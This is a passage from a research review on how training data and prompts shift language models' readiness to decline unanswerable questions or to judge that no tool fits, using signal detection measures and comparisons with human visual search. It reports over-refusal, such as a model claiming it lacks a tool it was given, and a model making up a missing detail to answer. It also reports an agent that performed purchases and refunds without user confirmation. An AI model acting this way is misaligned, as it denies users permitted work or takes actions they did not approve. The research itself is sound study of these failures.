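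Adding "Unknown" to four-option exam questions had little effect. The three models chose it for only 4–7% of the questions in LogiQA, a set of logic questions from civil service exams. Difficulty can't fully explain the contrast with the true-or-false puzzles, because LogiQA was at least as hard for the models, which got 51–73% of its questions right.

Models may instead have learned how often questions in each format lack a definite answer, which could make them too ready to decline in one format and too reluctant in another. Both collections of true-or-false puzzles include some for which "Unknown" is the correct answer, while exam questions almost always have a correct option. Ling and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Testing it would require training models on different shares of "Unknown" answers and then giving them the same puzzles.

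## Does the share of unanswerable cases in training change how often a model declines?

In the most direct test so far, models declined more often when a larger share of their training problems had no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open-weight models on mathematics problems and varied the share that were unanswerable. At 1%, the models still tried to solve nearly everything, but at 10%, two of them declined about 80% of unanswerable questions. It is less clear whether the models had learned how rare unanswerable problems were, because the number of unanswerable examples changed along with the share.

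### Five mixing ratios

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a program scores each of the model's attempts and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. They took their problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000, mostly from competitions. They had another model, o3-mini, make some of the problems unanswerable, often by removing a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The solver has to use the average of the remaining numbers to find the erased one. The rewritten version omits the starting number, so it has no single answer. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and gave an answer anyway.

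The rewritten problems replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training set. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. If a problem had an answer, the model earned one point for giving it and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a problem had no answer, only "I don't know" earned the point. Because the reward depended on whether the problem was answerable rather than on whether the model was honest about its ignorance, "I don't know" served much the same purpose as "none of these".

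Shi and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: competition problems rewritten in the same way, simpler word problems, and factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" The table shows roughly how often three of the models declined, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | 0% unanswerable in training | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
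| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% |

The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, declined at most about 25% of the questions when 0% or 1% of its training cases were unanswerable, about 75% when 10% were, and 98% when 50% were.

When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, each model's average accuracy across five sets of answerable problems fell by two to four percentage points. Accuracy fell further at 50%, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Wrongly declining may not explain all of this loss. Each unanswerable problem replaced an answerable one, so models trained at 50% had only half as many answerable problems to learn from. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also lost about two points at 10%, although it still declined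 hardly any unanswerable mathematics problems.

The training examples weren't perfect either. Two of the researchers checked 300 problems that o3-mini had rewritten and judged 87% of the rewrites successful. Some of the rest may still have had an answer, in which case the scoring would have rewarded models for declining problems they could have solved.

### Was it the share that mattered?

When 0% of the training problems were unanswerable, declining never earned a point, and all four models declined less often after training. On the simpler word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of declining fell from 30% to 8%. But the lack of reward for declining could explain this drop, whatever the models learned about how common unanswerable problems are, so this part of the experiment can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the incentive.

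Making it possible to earn a point by declining was not enough to make the models decline much more often. This became possible when 1% of training cases were unanswerable, but the models declined about as rarely as they did at 0%. The large increase came between 1% and 10% for three of the models and between 10% and 30% for the fourth, under the same scoring rule.

The scoring rule also determines how much evidence a model should demand before it declines. Let m be the share of unanswerable problems, and let a be the model's chance of solving a problem if it has an answer. An ideal observer would then decline when

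likelihood ratio > a × (1 − m)/m

Suppose the model would solve half of the answerable problems like the current one. If 1% of training cases are unanswerable, the model should decline only if the evidence favours "unanswerable" by at least 49.5 to 1. That threshold falls to 4.5 to 1 when the share is 10%, and to about 1.2 to 1 when it is 30%. At 0%, no amount of evidence would be enough.

The rule also predicts that models will decline more readily on hard problems, because a is smaller. At a 10% share of unanswerable cases, a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem should decline once the evidence favours "unanswerable" by 0.9 to 1, so it should decline even if the evidence slightly favours "answerable".

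The results broadly fit this rule, but a simpler explanation is that models trained at 1% may have had too few chances to learn to decline. Reinforcement can only strengthen responses that the model gives. One per cent of the training set is about 400 problems, and 10% is about 4,000. If a model declined one unanswerable problem in ten, going through the training set once would produce about 40 rewarded refusals at 1% and 400 at 10%. A shortage of rewarded refusals might also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a share of 30%, if it seldom declined mathematics problems early in training.

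Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the reward as well as the share. If a correct refusal earned 11 points at a share of 1%, declining should require exactly as much evidence as it would for one point at a share of 10%, but the model would train on only a tenth as many unanswerable problems. If models trained in these two ways declined equally often, the balance of rewards would explain the results. If the model trained at 1% still hardly ever declined, the number of examples would be the more likely cause.

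### Did the criterion or the sensitivity change?

Shi and colleagues report accuracy on answerable problems but not how often the models declined them, so we can't calculate a criterion. We can still use accuracy to limit how high that rate could be. After training at 10%, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so it can't have declined more than 12% of them. It declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems. If the two sets are otherwise comparable, its sensitivity (d′) was at least 2.1. The same calculation gives minimums of 2.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.6 for Llama.

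These models were therefore good at telling the two kinds of problem apart, and weren't just declining more problems of both kinds. They may have relied partly on differences in style, since the two sets have different authors.

It is less clear whether the models could already do this before training. The two instruction-tuned models (those already trained as assistants) often reached their final rate of declining within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. This speed would be easier to explain if the instruction-tuned models could already recognise many unanswerable problems and mainly had to learn to decline at a lower level of confidence. Measuring false refusals before and after training would settle the question.

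The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. Although the training problems were all mathematical, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of the unanswerable factual questions when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 1% when none were. Shi and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have done just as well.

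### What happens in ordinary training

Developers' usual training methods also change how often models decline, although nobody controlled the share of unanswerable questions in the training described here. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including questions that models should decline because they have a false premise, lack a necessary detail, or have no known answer. The study tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

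The model learned to imitate example responses in the first stage and to produce the kind of response that people prefer in the second. Both stages generally made it decline more of the questions it should decline. The third stage, reinforcement fine-tuning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, made it decline less often.

After the first stage, the model declined far fewer questions with missing details, even though it was getting better at declining other kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example responses may have included too few questions of this kind. If so, the rarity of one kind of unanswerable question in training can make a model less likely to decline that kind without making it less likely to decline others.

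They also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They were worse at declining even in mathematics and science, where they were better at answering questions that had an answer. Developers trained both models by having them imitate written-out reasoning, not by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only kind of training that makes models less likely to decline.

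Part of the problem seems to be that models need a lot of doubt before they decline. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. In one example, a model made up the missing detail and used it to solve the problem. A prompt describing when to decline also made models decline more unanswerable questions, without making their refusals much less accurate. But doubt wasn't a reliable sign that a model should decline. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts expressed in the reasoning as abstentions, they found more abstentions, but a smaller share were justified.

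Letting one model reason longer didn't make it decline more unanswerable questions either. As its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), its accuracy improved, but it declined no more of these questions in one set and fewer in another.

Rewarding correct final answers can also make models call tools more often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* found that the number of turns with a tool call rose by 65% during such training. Also rewarding efficiency cut tool calls by 67% in a smaller model and 61% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. These were mostly unnecessary calls, rather than calls to unsuitable tools. The result shows that rewards can change how readily a model acts, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise an unsuitable tool.

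### The kind of unanswerable example

Researchers included unanswerable questions in training data before these experiments. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Listen, Think, and Understand*, had a language model write 3.7 million questions and answers about sound recordings. About 6.5% of the questions, or roughly 240,000, couldn't be answered from the information about the recording. Gong and colleagues kept these questions to teach their model what it doesn't know. They used only one mixing ratio, so we can't tell whether 1% or 20% would have worked better.

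Including many unanswerable questions in training doesn't help much if they are too easy to spot. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained models to answer questions from a passage of text. They made unanswerable examples by pairing questions with random passages, so a question about who played King Joffrey might come with a passage on a different subject. They then tested the models with random passages and with two harder kinds written by ChatGPT.

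| Unanswerable training examples | Declined: random passage | Declined: passage on the question's subject | Declined: passage that mentions the answer in another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages only | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first model had evidently learned to decline when a passage was unrelated to the question. It still answered when given a passage about King Joffrey that didn't name the actor who played him. Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, which resemble answerable ones, almost completely fixed the problem.

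The same model declined 98% of one kind of unanswerable question and 1% of another, so a single threshold for declining can't explain its errors. It was very good at detecting a change of subject but poor at detecting a missing answer. The SQuAD examples probably made the second model better at detecting missing answers. But the comparison covers only unanswerable questions, so the second model may also have declined more questions that had an answer. Adding the SQuAD examples also increased the number of unanswerable questions in training, so the kind of example wasn't the only thing that changed.

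Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the number fixed. They chose 2.5% of the examples in ordinary training data for assistants, using a method that estimates how much each example affects a model's tendency to decline. Many of the chosen examples contained questions that a model might reasonably decline. They replaced the response in each chosen example with a statement that the question couldn't be answered, then trained four open-weight models on the result. For comparison, they made the same change to a random 2.5% of the examples.

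Both versions added the same number of refusals to the training data, but the models declined considerably more unanswerable questions when the refusals were in the chosen examples. Replacing the responses with ones that encouraged answering had the opposite effect. How often a model declines therefore depends on which examples contain the refusals, as well as how many refusals there are.

Deleting the chosen examples, or giving them twice as much weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. The share of unanswerable questions could still matter. If a chosen example already had a confident answer, deleting it would add no refusals, and giving it more weight would only train the model on the same answer again.

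The extra refusals were mostly justified, because they were concentrated among questions with false premises or unknown answers, the two kinds that Luo and colleagues had used to choose the examples. They found no sign of a general loss in accuracy. The model seems to have become better at recognizing which questions to decline, rather than more willing to decline any question. The same method was less selective when they used it to make a model refuse harmful requests. The model's score on one set of harmless requests fell from 52% to 25%, although its score on another rose.

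### When no tool fits

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen et al., 2024) found that training small models to choose the right tool made them worse at detecting when no tool was right. The training data was the public APIGen collection, which isn't meant to include any such cases.

To fix this, they took 7,500 of the examples, removed the correct tool from each list, and changed the correct response to an empty list. They added these to the original 60,000, so the modified examples made up about 11% of the training data.

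They also varied the share of none-fits cases while keeping the total at 10,000 examples. As the share rose, the model became better at recognising that no tool fitted and worse at making calls. The overall score on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard was highest at a share of about 10%. The best share would probably be larger on a test with more none-fits cases.

We would expect a trade-off like this if the criterion had moved, but it doesn't prove that the criterion did move. A model can also lose marks on calls by choosing the wrong tool or filling in the wrong details. As the share of none-fits cases rose, the model had fewer examples of correct calls to learn from, so it may have become worse at both.

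### Tools that almost fit

Like multiple-choice options, unsuitable tools are harder to reject when they nearly fit. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as checking whether a game was on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool available checked for sales on Nintendo Switch games, so it couldn't help, but the request supplied both of its required inputs, a title and a region.

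Liu and colleagues gave five models requests paired with tools that matched some details of the request but didn't fit it. The models called these tools in 11–42% of cases. With random tools instead, the same models made a call less than 0.2% of the time. Adding more matching details raised the rate of wrong calls to as much as 90%.

Many of these errors seem to occur because details in the request match the tool's inputs. In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced one of the tool's inputs with one that the request didn't supply. The tool still couldn't do what the user wanted, but false calls fell by 58% in one model and 83% in another.

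They also found two competing processes inside the models. One checks whether the tool serves the user's purpose and discourages a call if it doesn't. The other matches details in the request to the information the tool needs and encourages a call. Changing the balance between the two reduced errors by about 80%, with no loss of general ability to use tools. The models therefore had some information about the mismatch that they weren't fully using.

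A test with random tools would miss most of this problem, and training on random tools might not fix it, just as training on random passages did not fix it for questions about a text. The examples in *Hammer* are somewhat harder than random pairings because the remaining tools came from the same original list as the correct one, though some of them might still have had little to do with the request.

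### Too many refusals, too few, and the wrong kind

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) show how much the number and kind of refusals can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on about 21,000 examples. Roughly 6,000 came from a simulated office they had built, and the rest came from public collections.

The public examples included many stock refusals, such as statements that the assistant had no tool for the task. After the model was trained on these examples, its accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard's standard calling tasks fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It made no call for 374 of 400 simple requests that each needed one. In 255 of these cases, it replied that it didn't have the tool it had just been given. Tests in the simulated office didn't reveal this problem, because the model succeeded at over 99% of the tasks there.

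Removing 1,751 public examples with stock refusals, and limiting those that began without a tool call, restored calling accuracy to 84.8%. But every remaining public example contained a call, and the model recognised only 75.0% of the standard requests that no tool fitted, down from 88.8% before any of this training. The same training data reduced this figure from 81% to 35% in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

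Kovalenko and Redchych then tried two ways of teaching the model to decline again. In the first, they removed the necessary tool from 10% of the office tasks. The model learned to decline some impossible tasks in the simulated office, but on the leaderboard's standard requests it still recognised 75.0% of the cases where no tool fit.

Their other attempt used near-misses, which they made by replacing the original tools in public requests with one to three others on a similar subject. They kept only the cases that the original model had declined, and trained the new model on 1,500 of those responses. The new model recognized 89.6% of cases where no tool fit, up from 75.0%.

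We can estimate sensitivity and the criterion, c, from their counts of responses without a call. The table uses the leaderboard's "live" requests, which came from users. No tool was suitable for 884 of them, and 1,311 needed a call. As before, a positive c means reluctance to conclude that nothing fits.

| Training | No call when no tool fitted | No call when one did | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
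| Original model | 81% | 2.4% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| With stock refusals | 87% | 22.1% | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Stock refusals removed | 74% | 2.2% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Plus office tasks with a missing tool | 66% | 0.8% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Plus near-misses, without those office tasks | 77% | 1.4% | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The stock refusals made the model more likely to decline, but also worse at telling when it should. This loss was greater on the leaderboard's standard requests, where d′ fell from about 4 to 0.8. The model had learned to refuse requests that looked like calculations, whether or not it had a suitable tool.

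The office tasks with a missing tool added refusals to the training data, but the model then declined fewer live requests, including fewer of those that no tool fitted. Its criterion rose from 0.7 to 1.0. Kovalenko and Redchych think it had learned to decline when a tool was plainly absent, which doesn't help when a tool with a plausible name is available. In one error they found, a user asked for an external rate of return, and the model called a tool that calculates the internal rate.

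With near-misses, the model correctly declined more often and wrongly declined less often. The criterion hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from sensitivity. The improvement was small on live requests but larger on standard ones, where correct refusals rose by almost 15 percentage points and false refusals stayed close to zero.

Near-misses seem to have worked because they showed the model the distinction it needed to learn, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. There were 1,500 near-misses and about 600 examples with a missing tool. The near-misses also used a wide range of public tools, while the simulated office had 18 tools. That difference in variety could explain why removing the correct tool helped in *Hammer* but not here. Because the near-miss responses came from the original model, this training may also have restored an ability that the earlier examples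 had suppressed, rather than created a new one. The final score of 89.6% is about the same as the original model's 88.8%.

However, in 547 simulated shopping tasks, the near-miss model bought, cancelled or refunded something without the user's confirmation 64 times, compared with 24 times for the model trained without near-misses. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that training the model to distinguish more sharply between when to call a tool and when to decline made it less likely to ask the user first.

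## Do models adjust when told or shown how often the answer is missing?

Once a model's internal settings are fixed, any new information about the base rate has to come from the text the model is given. It can arrive in three ways:

- a statement in the prompt, such as "a tenth of these questions have no correct option"
- worked examples in the prompt, some of which have "none of these" as the answer
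- a run of cases in one conversation, where the model can still see the earlier ones

Most tests of models don't tell or show the model how often the answer is missing. Each question starts a fresh conversation, so the model has no information about the other questions. This is as if an experimenter recruited a new volunteer for every picture of luggage. Changing the share of questions without a correct answer in such a test can change a model's total score, but not how it answers any particular question.

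*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this. The study gave five models 300 school-level mathematics problems, each in a separate request, with "Something else" as the last of five options. "Something else" was never correct in one version, correct for a fifth of the problems in another, and always correct in a third. If this proportion has no influence, the score on the mixed version should be close to a weighted average of the other two scores.

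| Model | Score when "Something else" is never correct | Score when it is always correct | Weighted average for a 20% share | Actual score at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 97.7% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7% | 16.7% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.3% | 2.0% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.3% | 19.0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The predictions are all within about three percentage points of the actual scores. GPT-3.5's reasoning was correct for 80% of the problems in the third version, so poor arithmetic wasn't the main cause of its low score there. Song and colleagues describe models that kept recalculating to make their result match one of the listed numbers.

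### Stating the base rate

The best evidence on whether models adjust to a stated base rate comes from Laubrock, who asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. One of the two answers was always correct, so the study is only indirect evidence about questions where no answer fits. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were by an AI, and measured how much more probability each model gave to "AI" than to "human".

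The 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% statements covered six models (each before and after assistant training), three collections of texts, and both orders of the two answers. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards answering "AI" more often when the stated share was higher. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the prompt said. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, while the criterion changed by an average of 1.19.

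The models generally adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Before assistant training, they moved 6–51% as far as the ideal observer, which shifted by 2.77 in log-odds. After assistant training, five of the six moved 1.3–3.9 times as far as the ideal observer. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, moved less than half as far as the ideal observer both before and after training.

The size of the overreaction depended on the wording. When the sentence gave the same information but put the share of human texts first, the shift in the trained version of Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Trained models also gave more extreme probabilities overall, which may explain part of the apparent overreaction. The stated base rate still gained influence after training in five of the six models when measured against how much each model's log-odds varied between texts of the same kind, but by a smaller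 factor.

If models react to statements about missing answers in the same way, an accurate statement could make them too reluctant to say "none". Suppose a prompt correctly says that 10% of questions have no correct option. If both errors are equally bad, an ideal observer would say "none" only when the evidence favours it by more than 9 to 1. A model that made twice the ideal adjustment would say "none" only when the evidence favours it by more than 81 to 1.

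No one seems to have tested whether models respond differently when told that different shares of the questions have no correct answer. Researchers have instead told models that an answer might be missing, without saying how often. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) reports that such hints, whether in the instructions or in an example, made models considerably better at identifying unanswerable questions. The warnings in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* also reduced false answers. But a warning may only make the model aware that "none" is an acceptable reply, so these results don't show that models can adjust to a stated share.

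### Worked examples that are mostly answerable

Models often favour whichever answer is most common among the worked examples in their prompt, which researchers call majority-label bias. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical images. It kept the number of examples constant and varied the share that showed a malignant skin lesion or a collapsed lung. As this share rose, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave that diagnosis to more of the test images, and the increase was nearly linear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for skin lesions, but it declined to answer so many questions about chest images that its results for them were unreliable.

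The models could also learn different base rates for different groups of patients. When malignant lesions were more common among the examples with dark skin than among those with light skin, or the reverse, the models' predictions for the two groups moved apart by up to 30 percentage points. The gap between men and women in the chest images was only about 10 points, perhaps because the models were worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray. If models also learn separate rates of missing answers for different kinds of question, examples of one kind where nothing fits may have little effect on how they answer another kind.

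In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) study a closer parallel to a model that sees mostly answerable questions. They used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that decides whether another model's answer to a question about a video matches the correct answer. They kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of the four worked examples in its prompt ended in "yes". Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two question sets, and another model settled their disagreements.

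When one or two of the four examples ended in "yes", the judge accepted about as many answers as the people did. When three did, it accepted 86% of the answers in one set, where the people accepted 56.5%, and 83% in the other, where the people accepted 63.5%. The table gives c and d′, calculated from the judge's errors with rejection as the category to detect, so a positive c means a bias towards accepting answers.

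| Examples ending in "yes" | c, NExT-QA | d′, NExT-QA | c, MSVD-QA | d′, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 of 4 (different examples) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

This looks like the low-prevalence effect. When rejections were rare among the examples, the judge's criterion for rejecting rose sharply, while its sensitivity stayed within the range of the other sets. The size of the shift isn't unreasonable, since a judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.8 that expects only a quarter of the answers to be wrong does best with a criterion (c) of about 1.4.

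But the same judge hardly moved when three of the four examples were rejections, although it should have moved equally far in the other direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so a majority of "no" examples first has to cancel that lean. This explanation does not fit well with the balanced examples, which produced no clear lean in either direction. If the asymmetry is real, adding many none-fits examples to a prompt may lower a model's criterion less than a lack of them raises it.

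The evidence for the asymmetry is thin because only one set of examples had mostly "yes" answers and only one had mostly "no" answers. The "yes" set also contained a different mix of question types. When the prompt contained a single example, the judge accepted 5 to 7 percentage points more answers if that example ended in "yes", which supports the direction of the effect. But results with one example varied by up to 18 points depending on the example used, so comparing two particular prompts can easily mislead.

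### Examples with no correct answer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave models worked examples in which "none of the above" was always correct, then tested them on questions where it was also always correct. A model that followed the pattern in the examples would choose "none of the above" every time. The table shows how often the models chose it on MMLU questions that they had reliably answered before the correct option was removed.

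| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 49% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 25% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17% | 7% |

Most of the models improved, but none came close to 100%, and Llama 2 13B got worse. On medical questions, it stopped choosing "none of the above". These are old models, and stronger ones may learn more from examples. The test also had no questions with a correct option besides "none of the above", so we can't tell how often the examples would have led models to choose it wrongly.

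Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, measured both kinds of error in 13 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to answer doctors' questions by quoting from a report on a patient's scan, or mark the question unanswerable. The doctors had written their questions without seeing the report, and 154 of the 614 were unanswerable. Each question came with no examples, one or two answerable examples, or two answerable examples and one unanswerable example.

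The unanswerable example asked about stones in the gallbladder, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. Adding this example reduced the average rate of false answers from 17.1% to 14.3%, but raised the rate at which models wrongly declined answerable questions from 10.5% to 14.2%. When models answered, they quoted the reports as accurately as before.

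These averages give a d′ of 2.2 before the unanswerable example and 2.1 after it, while c falls from 0.15 to zero. The models seem to have become more likely to decline without getting better at telling which questions to decline. Across the 13 models, the example led to 272 new refusals of answerable questions, and about three-quarters of these replaced a reasonably good answer.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The average number of wrong decisions about whether to answer rose from about 75 to 87 per model. With a quarter of the questions unanswerable, a c of zero is ideal only if a false answer is three times as bad as a false refusal. That may well be true when a doctor relies on the answer, but the models had no information about how harmful each kind of error would be.

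One model, Llama 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers. Sinha and McDonald used only one unanswerable example and always added it as the third, so they can't tell whether the change came from the example's lack of an answer, its particular content, or the number of examples.

The two answerable examples, by contrast, didn't make the models noticeably less likely to decline. The average false-answer rate was 17.5% without examples and 17.1% with both. The prompt always said that a question could be unanswerable, and two examples are weak evidence that this never happens.

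Worked examples can also improve sensitivity. When Laubrock gave models 16 labelled texts, half by people and half by an AI, sensitivity (d′) rose reliably in most of the conditions tested. Two examples hardly helped. Because the labels were evenly split, they gave no information about which category was rarer, so the improvement probably came from seeing what each kind of text looked like. A prompt with enough varied examples in which no answer fits might teach a model to recognise such cases better, although the radiology experiment found no sign of this with one example.

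Examples are less effective at changing a model's standard for a category. *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning* (2026) tested image-reading models on industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and video surveillance, with a context that called for one of two standards. Most of the models gave the same answer under both standards for over 80% of the images on which the standard mattered. More examples helped only a little.

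### Runs of cases in one conversation

In the pooled test from *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, five questions share one list of answers, so a model could notice that several of them have no good match. The prompt allowed "none" without saying how often it would be correct. When the experimenters varied the share of deleted answers from 20% to 80%, Gemini 3.6 Flash's false-answer rate changed by only eight percentage points.

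An ideal observer who knew how often the answer was missing would have changed its false-answer rate far more. With this model's d′ of about 1.7 from the main test, and both errors treated as equally bad, the ideal rate is about 50% when one answer in five is missing and 5% when four in five are. The model's small change suggests that it barely adjusted to the share of missing answers, but it had only five questions to judge from and no feedback. Deleting more answers also shortens the list and removes some of the competing options, which could change the evidence for each question.

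Longer runs of questions might have more influence, as they do on people who receive feedback. A model in a long conversation is seldom told whether its answers were right, but its earlier replies stay in its context and might act like worked examples. After 50 replies in a row that each picked an option, the model could be more likely to pick one again, even if some of those choices were false answers. No one seems to have tested this by putting the same none-fits questions at the end of conversations with different mixes of earlier questions.

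*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) comes closest to a study of long runs. Three small open-weight models called the same tool repeatedly, and it failed at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at about 28 words, at a failure rate of one call in 20. Length levelled off at 17–19 words at the three lowest failure rates. The models also tended to report more confidence when failures were rarer.

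This is weak evidence about detection, since a model that has been told to explain a failure doesn't have to notice it. At the three rarest rates, the original random runs produced no failures, so Mao forced some in a second set of runs. The experiment also replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, so the models couldn't see the whole run at once.

Any future experiment on drift would have to account for the effect of long prompts. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that adding unrelated text to a question about an image generally made models less accurate and more likely to answer "no". Shuffled text had much the same effect. To tell whether a model says "none" more often late in a conversation because of how many earlier questions had no correct answer, we would need to compare equally long conversations with different shares of such questions.

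### Visual search by models

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave models the kind of search task that psychologists use with people. The models saw displays of 4 to 32 letters and had to say, for example, whether there was a red T. Half of the displays contained the target. In the harder version, the other letters were red Ls and black Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target.

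On 32-letter displays in this version, the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 54% for o4-mini. Almost all the errors were misses, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to nearly every one of these displays. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes the same tendency in simpler models, which do well on displays without a target only because they rarely report one.

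These weaker models reported absence too readily, whereas models answering multiple-choice questions tend to report it too rarely. Models therefore can't have a general bias towards finding that something fits. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the kind of question. The logic puzzles, for example, also made models too ready to answer "Unknown".

Wick also counted the tokens that models used to reason before answering, as a rough equivalent of the time people take. The human times came from an earlier experiment with a similar search, in which the target shared one feature with some of the other items and a second feature with the rest. People took about 26 milliseconds longer for each added item when the target was absent and 9 when it was present, because they have to check more items to be sure that there is no target. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern when it searched for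 a red T among red Ls and black Ts, using about 3 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5 when it was present. But when all the letters were black, it used 12.5 extra tokens per letter without a target and 3.8 with one, as we would expect from a person. How much a model reasons to confirm that a target is absent therefore seems to vary with the task.

People and models also attend to somewhat similar parts of a scene. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared their attention maps for 2,413 everyday scenes that didn't contain the target. When the Qwen model was searching for an object, its map had an average correlation of 0.45 with where people looked during the same search, and 0.19 with where they looked when viewing the scene freely. This shows that the goal affects what the model attends to, but the correlations don't measure how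 much evidence the model needs before saying that the object is absent.

None of these experiments seems to have varied how often a target appeared, so they can't show whether models have a low-prevalence effect in visual search. In Wick's experiment, each display went to the model in a separate request, so changing the share of displays with a target wouldn't have been enough to test for the effect. The prompt would also have to state the share, give examples that reflect it, or include the earlier displays.

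## Which remedies for missed rare targets have worked in human screening?

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find a larger share of the rare targets, but also increased false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly, having two people search together, and adding other targets that appeared often didn't increase that share.

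A rise in both hits and false alarms suggests that people had lowered their criterion. When targets are rare, this can add many false alarms for each extra target found. In breast screening, about 0.5% of images might show cancer, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. Suppose a radiologist with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 and a criterion (c) of 1 reads 10,000 images, 50 of which show cancer. The radiologist would find 30 of the cancers and raise 122 false alarms. Lowering c to 0.5 would find nine more cancers but add about 277 false alarms, or roughly 30 for each extra cancer.

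If the radiologist's sensitivity rose to 3 instead, they could find the same nine extra cancers without any more false alarms. A screening programme may reasonably accept either improvement, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second test. But we still need to know which kind a remedy produces, because only higher sensitivity avoids the extra false alarms.

### Making targets seem more common

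In the burst experiment, half the trials in the burst had a target. People received feedback during the burst but not on the ordinary trials, where targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people therefore used the burst to estimate how common targets were overall. Participants' criterion stayed lower after the burst ended, in this experiment and in a later one with airport security officers, so bursts are among the few remedies that researchers have tested on professionals.

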